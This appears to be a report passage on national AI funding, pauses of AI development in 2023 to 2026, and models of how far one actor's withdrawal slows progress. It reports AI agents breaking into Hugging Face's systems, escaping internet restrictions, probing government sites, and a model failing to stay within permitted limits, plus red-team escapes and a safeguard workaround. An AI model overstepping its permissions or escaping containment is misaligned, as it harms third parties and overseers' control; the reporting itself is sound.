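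Moonshot, the programme closest to the old idea of a cognitive system, is much less prominent. The Cabinet Office began it in 2020 with a fund of about ¥100 billion for several unrelated goals. One is to develop robots by 2050 that learn by themselves, adapt to their surroundings and work alongside people. By 2030 the planners want robots that more than 90 per cent of people feel comfortable with. In one project, Shigeki Sugano's team at Waseda University is building AIREC, a humanoid meant to do housework and help nurse elderly people. In demonstrations it has turned a man onto his side. Some twenty years earlier, the EU's CoSy project had imagined a household robot, Fido, that would clear the table, so the 2050 target at least allows for how slowly this work has gone.

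### How much of the EU's €200 billion is EU money

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. The total included about €150 billion pledged by a group of companies and investors. The other €50 billion was to be public money, much of it from existing programmes.

The most concrete part of the EU's programme is a €20 billion plan for four or five AI gigafactories. These are data centres with about 100,000 advanced processors each, where European companies and researchers could train very large models. The Commission had received 76 expressions of interest by June 2025. Under the scheme's rules, the EU pays up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, the host countries pay at least as much as the EU, and private investors pay the rest.

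If the equipment for one gigafactory cost €4 billion, the EU would pay at most €680 million. If the host country paid the same, companies would need to put up the remaining €2.64 billion and would expect customers in return. The EU's share of the whole €20 billion could not exceed €3.4 billion, so the Commission cannot build the gigafactories alone if investors lose interest. The Human Brain Project had a milder version of this problem with its partners.

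| Sum | Who pays |
|---|---|
| €200 billion, InvestAI | Companies and investors about €150 billion; public bodies the rest |
| €20 billion, gigafactories (within InvestAI) | EU up to 17 per cent of equipment; states at least the same; companies the rest |
| €10 billion, AI factories and supercomputers, 2021–2027 | EU and member states |
| About €1 billion a year, AI research and deployment | EU |
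| €107 million, RAISE pilot | EU |

The "AI factories" in the third row are smaller and further along. By October 2025 the EU and its member states had chosen 19 sites. Each is built around a public supercomputer and offers start-ups computing time and advice. The most powerful of these machines, JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia processors.

Research grants still come mainly from Horizon Europe, which has about €93.5 billion for all subjects from 2021 to 2027. Its AI calls work much like the cognitive systems calls did, and cover robotics, trustworthy AI and, since 2024, generative AI for fields such as health and manufacturing. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 partners, is building open models for all the EU's official languages. Its budget of €37.4 million, which includes €20.6 million from the EU's separate Digital Europe programme, is not much more than Korea spends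 on renting processors for one team for half a year.

RAISE, launched in November 2025, is a pilot for a "virtual institute" that would give scientists in different countries computing time, data and training. Like the American Genesis Mission, it uses AI to help other sciences. The Commission also said it wanted to double Horizon Europe's yearly spending on AI to more than €3 billion. This implies spending was already above €1.5 billion, so the usual figure of €1 billion must be based on a narrower definition.

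For 2028 to 2034, the European Commission has proposed €175 billion for research, nearly double the current amount, and €51.5 billion for digital technology within a new competitiveness fund. Both amounts cover more than AI. Every member government and the European Parliament must approve the overall EU budget, and such proposals are usually reduced before approval.

### The three compared

| | Period | Public money | Compute | Stated goal |
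|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, sovereign model project | From June 2025 | ₩200 billion announced at first | About 1,000 Nvidia B200s per team in late 2026 | 95 per cent of the best models' performance; now industry use |
| Korea, frontier programme | From March 2027 | ₩4.7 trillion proposed | 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs | Near the best Chinese open models |
| Japan, GENIAC | From February 2024 | About ¥8.4 billion in the first round | Rented cloud services | Stronger Japanese developers |
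| Japan, domestic model | From fiscal 2026 | About ¥1 trillion over five years, planned | Not yet fixed when announced | A trillion-parameter model for industry and robots |
| EU, gigafactories | Announced 2025 | EU at most 17 per cent of equipment costs, plus states | About 100,000 processors per site | European training of very large models |
| EU, RAISE pilot | From November 2025 | €107 million | Shared access to public computers | Faster science |

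Korea's frontier programme puts the most money into a single model. If the EU's gigafactories are built as planned, each will have about ten times as many processors as Korea intends to buy, but many users will share them and no single team will be entitled to use all of one.

### Whether American chips and models limit the funders

Nearly all of this compute comes from the American company Nvidia. All 13,000 chips in Korea's purchase are Nvidia processors. Amazon's cloud business supplied about 1,000 Nvidia H100s to the teams in GENIAC's second round. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which opened fully in 2021, uses Fujitsu's own processors. For its successor, Fujitsu is designing the main processor and Nvidia is designing the GPUs.

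This limits when the funders can act and how much their money buys. Korea cannot start its frontier model before Nvidia delivers, and it has to accept Nvidia's price. The government has little immediate choice. According to Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026), its 2027 draft budget sets aside ₩3.9 trillion for Nvidia GPUs, almost 200 times the ₩20 billion for adapting Korean AI chips to Korean models. Other chip projects narrow the difference somewhat, and LG and SK Telecom have Korean chip designers in their consortia. But those designers mostly make chips for running finished models, which is an easier market to enter than training.

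Chips limit the choice of research topic much less. Once a government has the processors in its own data centres, it can train models for the Korean language, nursing robots or fusion research, and it can require open weights or a safety test as a condition of access. Japan and Korea, for example, have the same chip supplier but quite different rules on training models from scratch.

Better chips would not free these programmes from the influence of foreign models. Korea dropped a team for using a Chinese component, but it still marks its models on an international index, sets its target by Chinese releases and, according to both Bae and Ryu, rewrote its whole plan because of one American model, Mythos. A government that measures success by the distance from another developer's model has to speed up whenever that developer does. In principle it could choose its own measure, such as how many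 hospitals use a model and how often it makes mistakes there. The contest's user and expert marks were a step in that direction, but the frontier programme now puts far more money into matching raw ability.

Korea's AI funding also depends on the AI boom. The Future Fund exists because Korean manufacturers are selling memory chips to the companies building American data centres. If those companies cut back sharply, Korea would have less tax revenue to spend on AI and less reason to hurry.

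### Money for safety research and testing

Neither Japan, Korea nor the EU publishes a single figure for AI safety research funding, and the identifiable sums are small. Korea opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, the laboratory that led Exobrain. The published outlines of Korea's 2027 budget list no separate funding for the institute. They include ₩70 billion for an AI security model, but this is meant to defend computer systems against attack, not to make the model itself behave safely.

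Korea's contest rewarded safety a little. Safety and reliability were two of the seven subjects in the NIA's tests. If all seven counted equally, these two were worth just over four of the contest's 100 points. Only 1.6 points separated the first team from the third, so even those four points could have changed the order.

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within a public agency for information technology. The institute has published guides to evaluating models and to "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It started with a few dozen staff, many of them on loan, and in late 2025 the government announced that it wanted to enlarge the institute considerably. The National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo also has a research centre on the transparency and reliability of language models. The centre trains its own models and publishes their data and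 weights, so outside researchers can check where a model's behaviour comes from, which few companies allow.

In the EU, the Commission's AI Office put out a contract in 2025 worth about €9 million for help testing the most capable models, including for whether they could help make biological or chemical weapons. That is less than 0.05% of the €20 billion planned for gigafactories. The EU and its partners have also put more than €220 million into facilities where companies can try out AI in hospitals, factories, farms and cities, mostly to test whether a product works in a realistic setting. Horizon Europe also funds projects on trustworthy AI, but these mix safety with privacy, fairness and ordinary reliability, and the Commission does not separate these categories.

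## Attempts to halt or slow AI development, 2023 to 2026

Earlier funders cut AI research because it had disappointed them or because they wanted to spend the money on something else. Since 2023, people have tried to stop or slow it because it was working. Campaigners asked developers to stop, the US government made one developer withdraw its newest products, and in 2026 two leading companies interrupted their own work. Some local authorities also delayed data centres.

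### Two public appeals

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the developers did not agree quickly. The laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts. The signatories were asking for a slowdown, since training could resume after the pause, and they expressly excluded other AI research from the request.

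More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, including Stuart Russell, the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. None of the leading developers announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting an early version of the letter, not agreeing to it. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July, before the proposed pause would have ended in September.

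Even willing developers would have struggled to prove that they were complying. OpenAI had kept secret how much compute it used for GPT-4, and there was no standard measure of a model's power, so outsiders could not tell which other training runs were over the limit. The letter probably made it more respectable to ask for a pause, but politicians were already reacting to ChatGPT, and the two influences are difficult to separate.

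In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement. The *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The ban had no time limit, so this was a call for a halt in the strict sense. The signatories were an unusual political mix that included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people later added their names, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not.

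Nobody claimed to be training a superintelligence, so no developer had to cancel anything to comply with the statement. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released new frontier models before the end of the year. The later proposal that most clearly echoed the statement was a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, as Common Dreams reports. A run of incidents at AI companies had given them a more immediate reason than the statement.

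### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The US government did stop an AI product in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* that Fable 5 was the same model as Claude Mythos 5 with extra filters, which passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure.

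Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a government letter about both models. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to do this, according to a news report that Perez cites. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

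The department never published the directive or explained its legal basis. A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards seems to have prompted it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the demonstration the company had seen turned up only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any workaround. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if the company was right, people could get the same help from a competitor throughout the suspension. The company also argued that applying this standard to every frontier developer would essentially halt their new releases.

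On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). By then the company had trained a new filter to block the method that worried the government. It had also agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. That article says the freeze lasted roughly three weeks, while Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, says two. The public was without Fable 5 for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July.

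The directive restricted access to the models. By Anthropic's account, it did not mention training, and the company kept its weights, its chips and the right to build the next model. The ban on foreign employees using the two models may have slowed some research, because AI developers increasingly rely on their own models to write code, but neither side gave a figure. Any effect is hard to see in Anthropic's later releases. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical software blog techtrenches.dev, the company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

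An access stop and a development stop also affect different people. When access stops, customers notice within minutes and the developer starts losing revenue, so it has a strong reason to settle quickly. A development stop affects a model that no customer has seen. It may cost the developer nothing for months, and outsiders have trouble telling whether it has happened.

OpenAI faced a similar but milder restriction. In late June the government asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported. The government issued no order this time. It relied on voluntary testing agreements, the first of which dated from August 2024, and OpenAI complied under protest, according to Perez. OpenAI released the model generally on about 9 July, roughly two weeks after the request became public. For a few days at the end of June, the newest models from both companies were unavailable to most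 people, but the previous ones were still on sale.

People usually do not stop an AI system that is already in use. Perez had two language models independently classify about 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody had stopped the system. The exact share is uncertain because language models can misread incident reports and collections of incidents favour those that reached the news.

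### The company pauses of 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then interrupted its own work for the first of several times. Many of these interruptions affected reinforcement learning (RL), a later training stage that has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever earned a high score. Anthropic's delay at the end of the year affected pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

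| Company | What stopped | When it stopped | When it restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | After the July incident | After two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | On hold by 18 August | 28 August |
| OpenAI | Work on the Astra model that did not meet new security rules | 7 August | Gradually, as each piece of work met the rules |
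| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |
| OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | – |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Due to start in November | Planned for January 2027 |

OpenAI's July pause was only partial. On 20 July the company shut down a service that its training runs relied on, then restored it with more restrictions. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while researchers adapted. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause on the latest models intended for release, and some other research resumed during that time under stricter controls. The company disclosed the pause publicly on 18 August, after it had ended.

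OpenAI had meanwhile found a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules, so it would hold Astra back until it had suitable safeguards. A White House official told the news site Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The release began in early September, but outsiders cannot tell how long it was delayed because OpenAI had not previously published a release date.

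### Where OpenAI's chips went

The Astra restrictions provide the best measurement so far of what happens inside a company when it stops work on one model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the company's GPU allocation before and after 7 August. In the following week, the number of GPUs working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the number working on other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall.

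OpenAI published no absolute numbers, but these percentages are enough to work out the proportions. If A is the number of GPUs that were working on Astra and B the number working on everything else, then

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A.

Of every 100 GPUs, about 25 had been working on Astra and 75 on other models. A week later, about 10 were working on Astra and about 87 on other models. OpenAI had cut its Astra work by more than half, but the total number in use had fallen by only about 2 per cent.

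This substitution happened within a single company and took a week. Researchers who could not use Astra found other uses for the chips, which would have been very expensive to leave idle. The July shutdown had a larger effect on total computing because it hit a service that many projects shared. A pause meant to reduce AI research as a whole would therefore work better if it restricted something all the projects need rather than one model.

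OpenAI collected this evidence itself, it covers one week and only some RL work, and the company says only that the pattern is "consistent with" substitution. GPU use is also an imperfect measure of progress. A researcher who spends August on an older model may learn much less about the frontier than one who works on Astra, so the restrictions could have slowed the most advanced work considerably even though the GPUs stayed in use.

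Some of the slowdown also continued after the pauses ended. OpenAI began to monitor far more of its training and testing for signs that a model was doing something unauthorised, and it estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that the company was still holding back some smaller experiments when it restarted its largest RL run on 28 August.

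### The September pause and its end

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. OpenAI responded with a broader pause than in July. It covered training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company also decided not to resume training the model involved.

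OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training of its latest models, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) links the pause to that disclosure. The dates fit the chatbot incident better, because the pause began five days before the disclosure. As far as anyone has said, the government did not ask for the pause. President Trump told reporters that week that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

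OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They succeeded in several ways, and the company fixed the weaknesses they found. It also blocked the training systems from accessing the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

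OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found separate weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

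Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on the third day of OpenAI's 11-day pause. It must have trained the model well before then, so the release was not a response to OpenAI's difficulties. A pause that short, at only one company, gave the others no reason to change their plans.

Later in September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits. Like the June directive, the decision kept a model from customers, and OpenAI could still train others. But OpenAI acted on its own tests before anyone outside the company had the model, whereas the government had to recall one that was already in use.

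### What employees asked for and what Anthropic delayed

Employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* in late July, after the first OpenAI pause had begun. Its 1,293 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. They called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This request was more cautious than the one in 2023, asking that governments and companies be able to slow down together but naming no model or date at which they should.

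The letter's effect is easier to trace in executives' statements than in their companies' actions. In September, after Amodei published the first of two essays on pacing, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposals on the same day. OpenAI's pauses followed specific incidents and test results. There is little reason to think the letter caused any of them, although it may have made the pauses easier for the company to talk about.

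Anthropic's delay is a better candidate, because no incident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

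Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He does not want a full pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". The delay applies to one stage of one model, so Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and use its chips for other things. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that Anthropic will do so.

The techtrenches.dev blog objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. But Anthropic had already told investors, in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. This makes the delay more credible, as the blog concedes, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus takes a legal risk. It also means that Anthropic decided on the delay at least five weeks before presenting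 it to the public as a safety measure.

Anthropic had held a model back for longer earlier in the year. In October Amodei wrote that the company had kept Mythos from general release from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But the delay applied to sales of a finished model. Anthropic's researchers could still use Mythos to help build its successors, so the delay may have slowed the company's research very little.

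Under a smaller rule in the November announcement, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt. The rule would slow development a little even if customers already had the model, but the company decides which research counts as safety work, and a lot of research could plausibly be classed as either safety or capabilities work.

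### Local limits on data centres

Local authorities can slow AI development without having any view on it, by refusing or delaying permits for data centres after residents object. Residents usually object to a data centre's electricity and water use, noise or generators.

Texas recently paused approvals of on-site gas power plants for two months. This delayed one permit for OpenAI's Stargate Frontier campus by two months at most, and there is no sign that OpenAI moved any of the planned capacity. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a wider pause, but it would not affect projects that already have permits, so developers who expect it have a good reason to apply early.

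Local votes can block a site more firmly. A measure on the November 2026 ballot in Janesville, Wisconsin, would require residents' approval for large projects on a former General Motors site. Such a rule can keep a data centre out of one town but does not prevent the developer from applying in the next county.

Sometimes a developer can keep its site after a city rejects its project. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously not to annex the site of Project Blue, a proposed data centre that would have used the city's water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and bought its electricity from the regional utility. The council's refusal led the developer to switch to a cooling system that needs far less water, but did not stop the project.

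A national limit on data centres can move capacity to a neighbouring country. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 under strict conditions. Much of the demand went to Johor, across the border in Malaysia, which became one of the fastest-growing data centre markets in Asia.

The total effect of local opposition to data centres in the United States is hard to measure. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, counted $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones by early 2025. Those sums are large even compared with the roughly $250 billion that the four biggest technology companies invested in 2024. But developers often explore several sites for the same data centre, so a blocked project may reappear elsewhere under another name.

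The most likely serious delay is at OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico. If local objections hold up the permits for its power supply, the buildings could be finished before there is enough electricity to run the chips.

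## Whether one actor could stop AI development

The pauses and orders of the past few years each stopped part of one company's work while the rest of the industry carried on. A larger actor could stop more, but how much AI development slowed would depend on that actor's share of the work and how much of it others took over.

### A simple model of withdrawal

Suppose an actor accounts for a share s of all the effort that goes into AI development. It stops, and others replace a fraction r of what it was doing. The remaining effort is then

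1 − s(1 − r).

When research effort falls, progress probably slows by a smaller proportion, because researchers in a crowded field repeat each other's experiments and try the best ideas first. A convenient assumption is that the speed of progress varies with the square root of effort, so four times the effort gives twice the speed.

If an actor with 70 per cent of AI research effort stopped and others replaced half of that effort, 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 of the total would remain. If the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of effort, it would fall to about 0.81 of its previous level, and 12 months' progress would take 12 ÷ 0.81, or about 15 months. If an actor with 2 per cent of the effort stopped and nobody replaced it, the same progress would take about 12.1 months, a delay of about four days.

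The square root is an assumption. If speed were proportional to effort, the 15 months would become 18.5. The model also treats all effort as equally useful and keeps r constant, although replacement usually takes time to build up. One actor could halt development completely only if it were doing all the work (s = 1) and nobody else could start (r = 0).

Share of spending is a reasonable measure of s for grants and salaries, which another funder can replace. It greatly understates s when an actor controls an input that everyone needs. For example, a company might receive one per cent of all AI spending but make a machine without which nobody can produce advanced chips. Its s would be 0.01 by this measure, but if it withdrew, production of new advanced chips would stop for everyone. For such an actor, s should be the share of the work that depends on its product, and r the share of the supply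 that somebody else could provide.

### What happened when the United States limited stem-cell funding

Researchers have measured substitution in a case from biology. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal grants to study cell lines that already existed, but not to create new lines or work on them. Companies, charities and state governments could still fund either kind of work.

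In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) started with 16 core papers on these cells, listed in a government report published just before the decision. They counted how many later papers by American and by foreign authors cited these core papers each year. As a control they used RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, which also had its breakthrough in the United States in 1998. Laboratories could not easily switch between the two fields. If American work fell behind in stem cells but not in RNA interference, a general spread of science to other countries could not explain the difference.

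In 2002 and 2003, American output relative to the rest of the world was 59 per cent lower than expected from the control field. The shortfall averaged 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer detectable.

The top 25 American universities caught up almost completely, but other institutions did not. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, though it had to keep this research physically separate from anything with federal funding. Other scientists found partners abroad, and joint papers with foreign authors fell only in 2001. State money came too late to start the recovery, since New Jersey, the first state to pay out research grants, did so in December 2005.

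*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) followed the field to 2010 and found no significant effect on the American total. Americans took part in 34 per cent of stem-cell papers, the same share as in RNA interference. This result is compatible with a steep early fall, because researchers published only 42 papers on these cells in the five years after the 1998 breakthrough, too few for such a fall to show much in a count of 1,847. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* also reports no lasting decline in the American share.

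Germany, Japan, Italy and seven other countries restricted embryonic stem cell research itself, and most of them made it illegal. This group, which Vakili and colleagues call "constrained", produced 25 per cent of papers on RNA interference but only 11 per cent of those on embryonic stem cells. These restrictions therefore reduced national research far more durably than the American funding limit did, but the field still grew quickly in Britain, Israel, China and elsewhere.

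In the model's rough estimate, if Americans did a third of the work and their output fell by 59 per cent, world effort fell by about 20 per cent and 12 months' progress took 13.4 months. This probably overstates the slowdown, because some of the growth in foreign work replaced lost American work.

It is hard to say whether AI would recover faster or more slowly than stem-cell research did. Furman and colleagues suspect that private donors can replace public money only in fairly small fields. A stem-cell laboratory costs very little compared with 100,000 AI chips. But AI companies have customers, so their investors would need less persuading than Harvard's donors.

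### Funders, companies and governments

The table applies the model to the main candidates. The American and Chinese shares are close to each country's share of AI compute, the European share is a forecast, and the company's share and all the replacement fractions are guesses.

| Actor that stops | Share of effort | Fraction replaced | 12 months' progress takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public research funder | 0.02 | 0 | 12.1 months |
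| The European Union | 0.05 | 0 | 12.3 months |
| One leading company | 0.15 | 0.5 | 12.5 months |
| China | 0.10 | 0 | 12.6 months |
| The United States | 0.70 | 0.5 | 14.9 months |
| The United States, with no substitution | 0.70 | 0 | 21.9 months |

A 2 per cent share is generous to any public funder, because companies spend far more and pay for almost all frontier models themselves.

A leading company has a larger share of AI compute, but if it withdrew, its chips would soon be used for something else. According to Epoch AI, which tracks the industry's computing power, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Developers rent much of what they use from such firms, which would look for new customers if a developer left. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to the top developers now, but Epoch AI thinks they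 may capture a much larger share within a few years. One company's withdrawal would then matter more.

The United States is the only country whose withdrawal from AI development would make a large difference. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up there. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could make a company withdraw a model within hours.

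Whether other countries could replace half of the American effort depends on who gets the chips, so the US government's decision about exports could matter as much as its decision about its own developers. If the United States has 72 per cent of the world's AI compute, other countries have 28 per cent and would need another 36, more than doubling what they have, to replace half of the American share. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of the world's AI compute at 3.3 times a year. At that rate, manufacturers add the missing amount in about three months, although foreign data centres and power stations would take longer to build. If the US government closed American laboratories but let Nvidia keep selling abroad, other countries could replace that half quickly. If it stopped exports too, they would have to rely mostly on the chips they already had.

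Another measure of the effect is how soon someone else would reach the present frontier. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China stopped as well, the next developer might need a couple of years. Most of the best Chinese models are free to download, so six months is also a rough estimate of how far open models lag. The estimate dates from 2025 and relies on public comparisons of models, so it can miss systems that companies have trained but not released, such as Mythos in early 2026.

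Catching up with the frontier is also easier than advancing it. A Chinese company six months behind can learn from what American companies have already shown to be possible. Once it caught up, it would have to make new advances itself, with much less compute.

China has acquired about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, including the chips it makes itself. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If China alone stopped developing AI, the direct effect would be small, but the indirect effect could be larger because American companies and officials would lose the rival they usually cite as a reason not to slow down.

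The EU would make even less difference. In May 2025 Epoch AI described the role of Germany and France in large AI clusters as marginal, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes Europe will have around 5 per cent of global compute in 2031. But the Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine in the world.

### What the chip suppliers could withhold

An AI chip passes through several companies, and they are not equally hard to replace.

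Nvidia designs chips that provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. Google and Amazon design most of the rest. If Nvidia stopped, these two could order more of their own chips from the same factories, and Nvidia's engineers could find other employers. Customers could switch to the other chips, though they would have to rewrite software, which would take time and money.

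TSMC is harder to replace because it manufactures almost every leading AI chip, whoever designed it. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but they could not quickly take on that much work. If TSMC stopped, the supply of new AI chips would fall to almost nothing within months.

ASML has no competitor in EUV machines, but its withdrawal would take longer to affect AI because TSMC would keep the machines it has already installed. TSMC would have trouble building new factories and, later, keeping the old ones running without ASML's spare parts and engineers.

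High-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor and supplies it with data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. If one stopped production, the others would probably expand theirs, so the memory makers would be a strong chokepoint only if they acted together.

None of these companies can recall the chips that customers already have. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, and developers could keep training on that hardware. The suppliers also have little reason to halt sales. TSMC and the memory makers earn large profits from AI, and their governments would be unlikely to let them shut down an important export industry. A supplier is more likely to stop on a government's orders than by its own choice.

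### The record of export controls

The United States has used these chokepoints against China since 2022 to stay ahead in AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that this, rather than semiconductors themselves, was always the point of the controls. The controls are still the best available test of what happens when a state withholds chips from a rival that badly wants them.

US export controls have limited how much compute China can get. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main constraint is memory. China's leading memory company cannot buy EUV lithography machines, as AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* explains. If Huawei had to use only Chinese memory, its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028, according to Epoch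 AI. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre.

Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programs that support Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so Chinese developers would rather train on Western chips when they can get them. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads more than 2,000 companies that aim to make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. That goal covers older and simpler chips too, so China could reach it and still be short of the best ones.

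Smuggling also weakens the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, which Epoch AI says American rules generally permit.

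American policy has been inconsistent as well. Washington tightened its rules on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had been selling to China, and official exports paused. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei then overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least on paper. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow sales of the much more powerful H200. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls should remain because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia by itself.

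The export controls may well have slowed Chinese developers, who were still only about half a year behind in 2025 but might otherwise have been level. A halt would be much easier to undermine, because one hidden cluster could be enough to defeat it. The 660,000 smuggled chips would fill more than six clusters of 100,000, each large enough to train a frontier model in about three months.

### How governments could lose the option

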